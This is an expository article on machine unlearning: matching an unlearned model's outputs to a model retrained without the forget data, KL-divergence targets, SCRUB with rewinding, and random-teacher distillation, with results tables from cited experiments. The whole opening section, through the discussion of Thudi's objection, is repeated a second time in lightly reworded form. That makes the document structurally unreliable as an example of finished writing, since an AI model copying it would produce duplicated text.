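# Matching an Unlearned Model's Outputs to a Reference Model That Never Saw the Forget Data

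## What it means to behave as if the data had never been seen

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. The field began with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Later motives include copyright and safety. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites copyright suits such as the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, and some developers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

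The forget set is the training data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should remain. The original model is the model trained on both sets, before any unlearning. The retained-only model is trained from scratch by the same procedure, but on the retain set alone. Many papers call it the oracle, the retain model or the gold standard. A forget prompt is an input that asks for or continues something in the forget set.

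### Retraining as the standard

The retained-only model was trained without the forget set, so it learned everything it can do from the retained data. That makes it the natural standard for comparison, and *Unrolling SGD* (2021) calls retraining the "undisputed baseline" for exact unlearning.

This standard also determines how much a model should forget, which is less than one might expect. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain this in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* using a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts an example's given label when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a high score, because a model trained on it may learn to predict "chair", while a model that wasn't would predict "cat". An ordinary, correctly labelled cat has a score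 close to zero, because the other cats in the data teach the same thing. Unlearning has to remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. If the retained-only model still answers a forget prompt correctly, the unlearned model should too.

Retraining is exact but usually too expensive. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, ties the expense to the size of the model and the frequency of deletion requests. For frontier models, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that the original training pipeline or the records of where the data came from may no longer be available. Developers also need to know what to leave out, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, doubt that anyone can find every passage about a given subject in a web-scale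 corpus. One old workaround is to split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the models trained on the deleted records. Methods with guarantees of this sort tend to reduce accuracy or require large changes to the training process.

Researchers who want a retained-only model for comparison therefore work at a smaller scale. In TOFU, a widely used benchmark that Maini and colleagues built in 2024, researchers fine-tune an existing language model on questions and answers about invented authors. They then choose some of those authors as the forget set and fine-tune the same starting model on only the remaining ones to get the retained-only model, which costs very little.

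### How close is close enough

Training is random. A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same procedure on the same data gives a slightly different model each time. Exact unlearning means that the whole distribution of models coming out of the unlearning procedure equals the distribution coming out of retraining. The usual relaxation borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the full data, $F$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning algorithm. Then $U$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set $O$ of possible models and every forget set $F$,

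$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in O]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]+\delta$$

Suppose an observer runs a yes-or-no test on a finished model. The chance of a "yes" from an unlearned model may differ from the chance of a "yes" from a retrained one by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that occurs in 10% of retrained models must occur in between about 9% and 11% of unlearned ones. With ε = 3, the factor is about 20, so the upper limit for the same result is above 100% and has no effect. The first line of the definition limits how much more often unlearned models can show a trait than retrained models do, and the second limits how much less often they can show it.

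The definition concerns weights. A guarantee about weights extends to anything computed from them, including outputs, but the reverse does not hold, since two networks with very different weights can give the same answers. *Unrolling SGD* therefore distinguishes two notions of exact unlearning, one about the distribution of weights and one about the distribution of outputs. Comparing distributions over billions of parameters is impractical, so most empirical work looks at outputs. Ren and colleagues frame the whole task as finding the output distribution closest to that of the retrained model.

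Nothing in this forces the comparison to be with $A(D\setminus F)$ in particular. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, rewrite the condition as

$$\Delta\big(U(A(D),F),\ \mathrm{safe}(F)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where Δ is some measure of the gap between two distributions and safe(F) is a distribution of models that never trained on the forget set. They call the choice of safe(F) "somewhat arbitrary": any distribution will do if it does not depend on the forget set's contents and produces useful models. A different learning algorithm run on the retain set qualifies, and so does an ensemble of several retrained models. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, reach much the same place from the theoretical side. Their definition only requires that some "certifying algorithm" without access to the forget set exist. It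 can be ordinary retraining. It can also be the unlearning procedure itself, applied to a model that never saw the data and has nothing to forget. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) draws the consequence that the certifying algorithm's model may be very different from a retrained one.

The choice of reference matters because models that never saw the forget set can still behave differently. A small model trained on clean data and a large one retrained without the forget set both qualify, but they will answer many questions differently. The reference must also be useful, since a network with random weights is independent of the forget set too. Koloskova and colleagues describe a baseline that comes close to such a network. It limits the size of the original model's weights and adds enough noise to hide any trace of the data, accepting that the resulting model may be poor.

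*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) describes an objection to the whole approach. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no example in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. So even if retraining could have produced a particular model's weights, that doesn't prove the model has forgotten anything. I think the definition holds only as a statement about a procedure and the distribution of models it produces.

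## What it means to behave as if the data had never been seen

Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. The field began with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Other motives followed. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point to copyright suits such as the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Some developers also want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

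The forget set is the training data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should stay. The original model is the model trained on both sets, before any unlearning. The retained-only model is trained from scratch by the same procedure, but on the retain set alone. Many papers call it the oracle, the retain model or the gold standard. A forget prompt is an input that asks for or continues something in the forget set.

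### Retraining as the standard

The retained-only model never trained on the forget set, so it learned everything it can do from data that nobody has asked to remove. That makes it the natural standard of comparison, and *Unrolling SGD* (2021) calls retraining the "undisputed baseline" for exact unlearning.

This standard also determines how much a model should forget. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) explains this with a memorisation score: the probability that a model gives an example its assigned label when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model trained on it may learn to output "chair", while a model trained without it would not, so the score is high. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the score is close to zero because a model can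 learn the label from the other cats in the data. Unlearning should remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. If a model trained only on the retained data still answers a forget prompt correctly, the unlearned model should too.

Retraining is exact but usually too expensive. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, ties the cost to model size and the frequency of deletion requests. For frontier models, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that the original training pipeline, or the records of where the data came from, may no longer be available. Developers must also know what to leave out, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* how hard it is to find every passage about a given subject in a massive corpus. One old workaround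 splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the models trained on the deleted records. For large networks, methods that guarantee removal in this way tend to reduce accuracy or require large changes to the training process.

Researchers who want a retained-only model for comparison therefore work at a smaller scale. TOFU, a widely used 2024 benchmark from Maini and colleagues, starts by fine-tuning an existing language model on questions and answers about invented authors. Some of that material becomes the forget set, and fine-tuning the same starting model on the rest produces a retained-only model with a tiny fraction of the compute that full training takes.

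### How close is close enough

Training is random. A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same procedure on the same data gives a slightly different model each time. Exact unlearning means that the whole distribution of models coming out of the unlearning procedure equals the distribution coming out of retraining. The usual relaxation borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the full data, $F$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning algorithm. Then $U$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set $F$ and every set $O$ of possible models,

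$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in O]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]+\delta$$

For any yes-or-no test an observer might run on a finished model, the chance of a "yes" from an unlearned model may differ from the chance of a "yes" from a retrained one by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that turns up in 10% of retrained models must turn up in between about 9% and 11% of unlearned ones. With ε = 3 the factor is about 20, so the upper limit for the same result is above 100% and rules nothing out. The upper limit is there to prevent unlearned models from showing a trait much more often than retrained models do, and the lower limit prevents them from showing it much less often.

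The definition concerns weights. A guarantee about weights also covers anything computed from them, including outputs, but the reverse does not hold, because two networks with very different weights can give the same outputs. *Unrolling SGD* therefore distinguishes two notions of exact unlearning, one about the distribution of weights and one about the distribution of outputs. Comparing distributions over billions of parameters is infeasible in practice, so most empirical work looks at outputs. Ren and colleagues define the unlearning task as finding the output distribution closest to that of the retrained model.

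Nothing in this forces the comparison to be with $A(D\setminus F)$ in particular. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, rewrite the condition as

$$\Delta\big(U(A(D),F),\ \mathrm{safe}(F)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where Δ is some measure of the gap between two distributions and safe(F) is a distribution of models that never trained on the forget set. They call the choice of safe(F) "somewhat arbitrary": any distribution will do if it does not depend on the forget set and produces a useful model. A different learning algorithm run on the retain set qualifies, and so does an ensemble of several retrained models. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, reach much the same place from the theoretical side. Their definition only requires that some "certifying algorithm" without access to the forget set exist. It can be ordinary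 retraining. It can also be the unlearning procedure itself, applied to a model that never saw the data and has nothing to forget. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) draws the consequence that the certifying algorithm's model may be very different from a retrained one.

The choice of reference matters because models that never saw the forget set can still behave differently. A small model trained on clean data is as independent of the forget set as a large retrained one, but the two will answer many questions differently. The reference must also be useful, since a network of random numbers is independent of the forget set too. One baseline that Koloskova and colleagues describe comes close to such a network. It limits the size of the original model's weights and adds enough noise to mask any trace of the data, but the result often performs poorly.

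In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues describe an objection to defining unlearning by comparison with retraining. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets that share no examples can produce arbitrarily similar weights. A particular model may therefore have weights that retraining could have produced without having forgotten anything. The definition holds only if it applies to a procedure and the distribution of models it produces.

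### KL divergence and its two directions

Training a model toward a reference takes a number for how far one set of answer probabilities lies from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it.

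Distillation applies this by training a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model, so the student learns how the teacher ranks every possible answer as well as which one comes first. For a language model, the comparison covers all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next at each position in a text. Standard distillation minimises the forward divergence, which takes the teacher's distribution as its first argument (*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, 2026). It penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher rates as likely, which pushes the student to spread its probability over more answers. The reverse divergence takes the student's distribution first and penalises the student for producing answers the teacher rates as unlikely, but it ignores any of the teacher's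 answers that the student never gives (*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2026).

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a question about a person in the forget set has three possible answers, and the first is true.

| Model | True answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | KL, retained-only model first | KL, retained-only model second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
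| Retained-only | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Over-suppressed | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

For the original model, the forward sum is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.90) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.05), or about 1.76 nats. The reverse sum happens to be the same for these probabilities. The third model almost never gives the true answer, so it would rank best if only leaks were counted. But giving the true answer too rarely is also a mismatch, because the retained-only model guesses it one time in ten. The third model's divergence from the retained-only model is 0.37 nats in the forward direction and only 0.10 in the reverse. If its probability of giving the true answer fell to one in a million, the forward figure would rise to about 1.06 nats, but the reverse figure would rise only to 0.11.

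Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues observe that it has no rule for when to stop. The error on each example should rise only to the level of a model trained on the retained data alone, but that level differs from example to example and nobody has measured it. As a result, some examples are under-forgotten and others over-forgotten. Oracle matching supplies the missing target by fine-tuning the original model until its outputs agree with those of a retained-only model. SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, also uses a teacher model, but trains the student to disagree with it on forget examples.

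### A model that never saw the fact will usually guess

In the example, the retained-only model gave a spread of confident wrong answers and never said "I don't know", which is roughly how language models behave. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They explain that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has learned what statements about birthdays look like still cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. They add that later training tends to reward guessing, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

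Yuan and colleagues also found that a model trained only on TOFU's retained data makes up answers. Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the dataset's fictional authors, has a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother. In the model's answer, her father is a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. GPT-4o classified 74% of the model's answers to forget-set questions as hallucinations. The answers' word overlap with the true answers still averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably in part because an answer repeats much of its question.

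There are exceptions to this pattern. On another question about the same author, the retained-only model in *Confess What You Know* (2026) fell into meaningless repetition. By contrast, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retained-only TOFU model often correctly answered questions it had never been trained on, and some of those answers are hard to attribute to luck. The retained and forgotten authors resemble each other, so the model may be able to infer some of the facts.

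A stock refusal is thus a poor imitation of ignorance. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists templated refusals among the signs that let an outsider infer, with high confidence, that the data were once in the training set. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless advise against copying the reference model's guesses, because a false statement about a real person who asked for deletion could lead to a lawsuit and may force that person to publish the truth to correct it. Yoon and colleagues reply that avoiding these harms is a separate objective from removing the data's influence. A developer may well prefer a model that declines to answer, but that is a policy about what the model should say.

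### Two purposes

Whether a match is good enough depends on what the unlearning is for. When the purpose is privacy, nobody should be able to tell that the data were used. The standard attack is membership inference, in which an observer uses a model's outputs on an example to guess whether it was in the training set. Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that the error on the forget set should be only as high as a retrained model's, since unusually high error reveals the deletion. For privacy, then, matching the retained-only model is the goal itself, at least against an observer who sees only outputs. If that model can still output somebody's home town because it learned it from another source, the unlearned model may do so too.

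Capability removal aims to make the knowledge unrecoverable, so a model trained only on the retained data is useless as a target if it still has that knowledge. This can easily happen, because the forget set is often just a sample of the relevant data. Triantafillou and colleagues write $S$ for the sample and $S^{\text{full}}$ for every training example of the unwanted behaviour. The target for privacy is a model trained on $D\setminus S$, while the target for capability removal is one trained on $D\setminus S^{\text{full}}$. When $S$ contains only typical examples that the model never memorised, the privacy target is nearly the same as the original model, so reaching it requires almost no change, but capability removal may require large changes. Passing a membership test proves little about capability removal, since the model may have lost every trace of the sample and still have the knowledge.

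Checking only the answers to forget prompts can also mislead. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning taken from a competitor without permission. Teaching the model to refuse those exact problems would not remove the mathematical ability it gained from them. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the model on new problems and also trying to bring the forgotten material back. A relearning test does the second by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model on forget data and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. Any model can learn facts from text that states them, so the result must be compared with that of a model trained only on the retained data and given the same fine-tuning. If the unlearned model relearns much faster, the knowledge was still in its weights.

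The two camps use different terms. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. "Reference model" is more confusing because it has two meanings. For Yoon and colleagues, and in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), it means the model retrained without the data. For Yuan and colleagues and for Ren and colleagues, it means the model before unlearning, which many methods use to keep the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting. A small distance from the "reference model" on forget prompts therefore indicates success in the first sense and failure in the second. From here on, "reference" means whatever supplies the target outputs on forget prompts, whether that is the retained-only model or a stand-in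 for it.

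## SCRUB and other schemes whose teacher is disobeyed or ignorant

Two early schemes, from 2022 and 2023, use distillation for unlearning without a model trained only on the retained data. SCRUB trains the student to move away from the original model's outputs on the forget set. The other scheme trains the student to imitate an untrained network.

### How SCRUB trains the student

SCRUB starts with two copies of the original model. One is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and the other is the student. For an example $x$, the distance between them is the forward KL divergence:

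$$d(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

At the start $d$ is zero everywhere, because the two models are identical. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried simply increasing $d$ on the forget set. The student did get worse there, but it also got worse on the retained data, so they added two more terms. With $R$ for the retain set, $F$ for the forget set and $N_r$ and $N_f$ for their sizes, the student's training minimises

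$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in R} d(x)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in F} d(x)$$

The first term keeps the student near the teacher on retained examples. The second is the standard classification loss $\ell$ on those same examples, which rewards the correct label $y$ regardless of the teacher's output. The third has a minus sign, so it pushes the student away from the teacher on forget examples. The constants α and γ weight the first two terms. The classification loss protected the model's general accuracy slightly, but it sometimes reduced forgetting.

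Optimising all the terms at once made the loss oscillate, since moving away from the teacher on some examples interferes with staying close to it on others. SCRUB therefore alternates between max-steps, each a pass over the forget set that increases $d$, and min-steps, each a pass over the retain set that reduces the first two terms. It runs several extra min-steps after the last max-step to repair the damage from the max-steps. In one small experiment with five classes of photographs, the schedule was five max-steps, each followed by a min-step, and then five more min-steps. The method is sensitive to this schedule. With too few max-steps, the forget error dropped back down, and without the final min-steps, no point in training combined high forget error with low error elsewhere. Kurmanji and colleagues also say that reducing the learning rate during training is crucial.

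### A direction without a destination

Nothing in this procedure refers to a model trained only on the retained data. The forget term pushes the student away from the teacher's outputs without specifying what it should output instead. The term also provides no stopping point, because $d$ grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's most likely answer approaches zero.

In the three-answer example from the previous section, a student that exactly matched the retained-only model's probabilities would be 1.76 nats from the teacher, which is the original model. The over-suppressed model, which almost never gives the true answer, is 5.89 nats away, so it scores much better on SCRUB's forget term. Many other distributions also lie 1.76 nats from the teacher, and the forget term is the same for all of them. In practice, training ends when the forget error has risen without harm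 to the retain error, and the researcher's settings determine where that happens.

This is fine for some purposes. Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB to produce the highest possible forget error because a developer removing a bias may never want to see the old output again. SCRUB also does well when the original model's outputs on the forget set are plainly wrong. In one test, they swapped the labels of 50 photographs from each of two classes, trained a model on the result, and made the mislabelled photographs the forget set. Out of 200 test photographs from those classes, the original model confused an average of 92 with the other class, the retained-only model about 18, and SCRUB about 20.

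Removing a whole class is another easy case. A model that has never seen a class cannot output its label, so the retained-only model's error on that class is 100%, and maximizing the unlearned model's error matches it. When only part of a class is removed, the retained-only model can still classify some of the removed examples correctly, so maximizing error no longer gives a match. Kurmanji and colleagues tested this case by removing 100 photographs of one class from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while thousands of others from the same class stayed in the retain set. They used two image networks, ResNet and All-CNN, with three random seeds each. They also ran a simple membership attack, in which a classifier uses the model's loss on a photograph to predict whether it came from the forget set or from unseen photographs of the same class. An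 accuracy of 50% means the classifier does no better than chance.

| Model | Forget error, ResNet | Attack accuracy, ResNet | Forget error, All-CNN | Attack accuracy, All-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| Retained-only | 29.3% | 54.0% | 26.7% | 51.3% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% | 78.0% | 33.0% | 51.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.3% | 58.7% | 26.3% | 49.3% |

On ResNet, SCRUB's forget error was more than twice the retained-only model's, and the attack worked better against it than against the original model, so SCRUB left privacy worse than no unlearning would have. On All-CNN, its forget error exceeded the retained-only model's by only six points, and the attack did no better than guessing. Someone without a retained-only model for comparison would have had no direct way to know which result they had.

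### Rewinding to a better checkpoint

SCRUB+R, the version with rewinding, tries to fix this. It is the one place where a reference point enters the method, and it works as follows:

1. Build a validation set distributed like the forget set. If the forget set holds only photographs of one class, so does the validation set.
2. Run SCRUB to the end and save the student after every epoch.
3. Measure the final student's error on the validation set.
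4. Go back to the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The reasoning is that the final student has forgotten as much as it ever will, so anything it still gets right on held-out photographs must come from generalising over the retained data. A model trained only on the retained data would generalise in the same way, and its error on the forget set should be about the same as its error on similar photographs it never saw.

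The second half of that argument is sound, since a retained-only model has seen neither the forget photographs nor the held-out ones. The first half is less certain, because the final student has spent several epochs being trained to diverge from the teacher's outputs on 100 photographs of one class, and this may have made it worse on other photographs of that class. If so, the validation error is too high and the rewinding stops too late. The error on the whole test set can't rule this out, because damage to one class can be hidden in an average over ten.

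Rewinding worked very well on All-CNN, where the forget error was 26.3%, against 26.7% for the retained-only model. On ResNet, it took the forget error from far too high to ten points too low, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the three seeds, against 2.5 for retraining. The averages don't show whether the target error was wrong or no saved student was near it, though a run with five max-steps leaves few to choose from. Even this rough correction lowered attack accuracy from 78.0% to 58.7%.

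Small forget sets gave mixed results. Using a larger network and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Kurmanji and colleagues removed 20 photographs and got a forget error of 23% after rewinding, against 19.5% for retraining. With 10 photographs, the errors were 40% and 19%. These are averages over ten runs, but each photograph in the smaller set accounts for ten percentage points of a run's error, and the retrained models' error varied by about 16 points.

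Rewinding can only go backwards, so it does not help if SCRUB stops before the forget error is high enough, a failure that Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs held-out data that resemble the forget set, which are easy to find for a class of photographs but much harder to find when the forget set is everything one person ever wrote.

### Each example has its own stopping point

A deeper problem is that the target is an average error, which a rewound student can match while misclassifying different examples from a retained-only model. Suppose the retained-only model misclassifies three unusual photographs out of ten, and the student misclassifies three others. Both have an error of 30%, but they disagree on six photographs. The memorisation scores in the previous section suggest that such mismatches will be common, since retraining raises the error much more on some examples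 than on others.

Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem and credit Hayes and colleagues with identifying it. To measure it on SCRUB, they took a CIFAR-10 forget set and trained a collection of models without it. For each photograph, they fitted a normal distribution to these models' outputs. They then ran SCRUB and, at successive points in training, calculated the likelihood of the unlearned models' average output under that distribution. A high likelihood means that the output for that photograph has reached its retrained level.

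SCRUB brought different photographs to the right level at different times, then pushed many of them past it, and their likelihood fell again. No single checkpoint is right for all of them, so rewinding can at best choose a compromise. In the same test, oracle matching rarely overshot.

Georgiev and colleagues add that loss on retained examples should not be assumed to stay the same. A retained photograph may become harder for the model once similar photographs in the forget set are gone. SCRUB's first term works against this effect because it holds the student to the original model's outputs on every retained example, including those whose outputs retraining would have changed. In that sense, SCRUB has the wrong reference for some of the retained data and no reference for the forget set.

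### SCRUB on a language model

All of these experiments used image classifiers, the largest with about 138 million parameters, and Kurmanji and colleagues left language models to future work. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried SCRUB on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, after fine-tuning it on TOFU's 200 invented authors. The forget set was ten of those authors. They tested whether the model would still give an author's full name when the question supplied details such as the place and date of birth.

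SCRUB suppressed the names much earlier in training than either gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the forgotten answer becomes less likely. This is an advantage if the aim is quick suppression, but it is little evidence of a match with the retained-only model, because the test only checked whether the exact full name appeared. An invented name, a refusal and nonsense would all have scored the same. The suppression was also shallow, since fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other authors fully restored the names, and SCRUB was substantially more vulnerable to this than the other two methods.

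### A teacher that knows nothing

If the trouble is a missing destination, one answer is to supply one cheaply. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use two teachers. The competent teacher is the original model. The incompetent teacher is a network with the same job but random starting weights and no training. The student begins as a copy of the original model and minimises

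$$L(x)=(1-u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)+u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{random}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where $u$ is 1 for a forget example and 0 for a retained one. Training uses the whole forget set and a fraction of the retain set. There is no minus sign, so the student approaches both teachers and the loss has a minimum, which it reaches when the student gives the random network's outputs on forget examples and the original model's outputs everywhere else.

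This avoids SCRUB's endless push, but usually gives the model the wrong target. An untrained network tends to spread its probability fairly evenly. In the three-answer example, an even spread is only 0.15 nats from the retained-only model (taking the retained-only model first), because that model could not infer the answer from other data. If it could, and gave the answer a probability of 0.90, the even spread would be 0.70 nats away. Random outputs are therefore a tolerable substitute for ignorance of an arbitrary fact, but not when the retained data contain nearly the same information.

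Chundawat and colleagues are well aware of this. In their own example, a model that has unlearned Boeing aircraft should still classify most of them as aeroplanes, since it has seen other aeroplanes. A model that calls every Boeing an animal still has the information and is using it to be wrong. They propose a score for checking this without retraining, called zero retrain forgetting (ZRF):

$$\mathrm{ZRF}=1-\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in F}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_{\text{unlearned}}(x),\,p_{\text{random}}(x)\big)$$

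JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. A score near 1 means that the model's outputs on forget examples look like those of the random network. The ideal score is whatever a model trained only on the retained data would get, and Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the score on a test set as a substitute. This is much like SCRUB+R's use of a validation set and has the same weakness, since both rely on an average.

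In their main experiment, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, trained networks to predict the broad class, and removed one narrow class, such as rockets from a group of vehicles. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten photographs, the ZRF score, and a membership attack's estimate of the probability that those photographs were in the training data.

| Network and forgotten class | Accuracy: retrained / unlearned | ZRF: retrained / unlearned | Attack probability: retrained / unlearned |
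|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, rocket | 3% / 2% | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.00 |
| ResNet18, baby | 82% / 77% | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.58 |
| ResNet18, sea | 83% / 84% | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.42 |
| Vision Transformer, rocket | 9% / 17% | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.47 / 0.01 |
| Vision Transformer, baby | 92% / 77% | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.14 |

Like a retrained ResNet18, the unlearned one fails to classify rockets as vehicles but easily classifies babies as people, although its teacher had learned nothing about either. The other columns suggest that this is possible because accuracy counts only the top answer. A student can give nearly even probabilities and still be correct if "people" keeps a slight lead. The ZRF scores are close to 1 in every row, well above the retrained models' scores for babies and the sea, so the student's outputs have become nearly random where a retrained model's would be fairly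 confident.

The attack probabilities in the last column support the same conclusion. The retrained models show what the attack gives for photographs that were absent from training. For babies on the Vision Transformer, that probability is 0.91, while the unlearned model's is 0.14. Chundawat and colleagues treat a lower probability as better, but this is a large mismatch if the unlearned model should behave as if the data had never been there.

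Kurmanji and colleagues also tested the scheme, using their own implementation because no code was available. They tuned it for high forget error, which was not quite its inventors' goal. In their CIFAR-100 experiment with 10 forgotten photographs, more training brought the student closer to its random teacher but further from a model trained only on the retained data. The forget error was 66% after one epoch and 96% after ten, compared with 19% for retraining. Random guessing among 100 classes would be wrong 99% of the time. The student's general accuracy also suffered, with a test error of about 47%, compared with 38% for retraining.

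The results on CIFAR-10 were less one-sided. With ResNet, the forget error was 34.7%, closer to the retained-only model's 29.3% than SCRUB came with or without rewinding, though error on the retained data rose from zero to 14.5%. With All-CNN, the forget error was only 1.7%, so the scheme had barely removed anything. Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that it forgets poorly in every application they tried. The ResNet result is an exception if the goal is to match retraining, but the scheme is hard to rely on because it came nowhere near that goal with All-CNN.

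Later tests show that it can easily pass a check on outputs. *RULER* (2026) adapted the idea to tabular data, replacing the competent teacher with true labels, and the student passed the output-level evaluation for all three forget-set sizes. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), accuracy on the forgotten class was zero for eight of the ten classes tested, but one relearning method restored it to between 70% and 98%.

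### Two teachers for a language model

An ignorant teacher can do much more harm to a language model, which chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every position. In *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Savelli, Munis and colleagues (2025) used the two-teacher scheme in a contest on removing sensitive content from language models. They worked with OLMo-1B, a small open model. The organisers supplied it along with the material to forget: invented stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and addresses, and real documents from the model's own training data. The loss is the one above, averaged over every token position.

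They tried two ignorant teachers. One gave random, nearly uninformative probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the other was the base model before it was fine-tuned on the contest data. The base model is much more like a retained-only model, since it writes normal English and has never seen the invented people. But it doesn't help with the real documents, because they were in its training data.

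| Method | Retain score | Forget score | Membership score | MMLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.265 | 0.088 |
| Random teacher | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.234 | 0.406 |
| Base-model teacher | 0.060 | 0.930 | 0.462 | 0.255 | 0.239 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.029 | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.229 | 0.371 |

Higher is better in every column. The retain score measures how much of the retained texts the model can still reproduce, and the forget score measures how little of the forgotten texts it can reproduce. The membership score is 1 when an attacker can only guess. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25, and even the original model scored barely higher.

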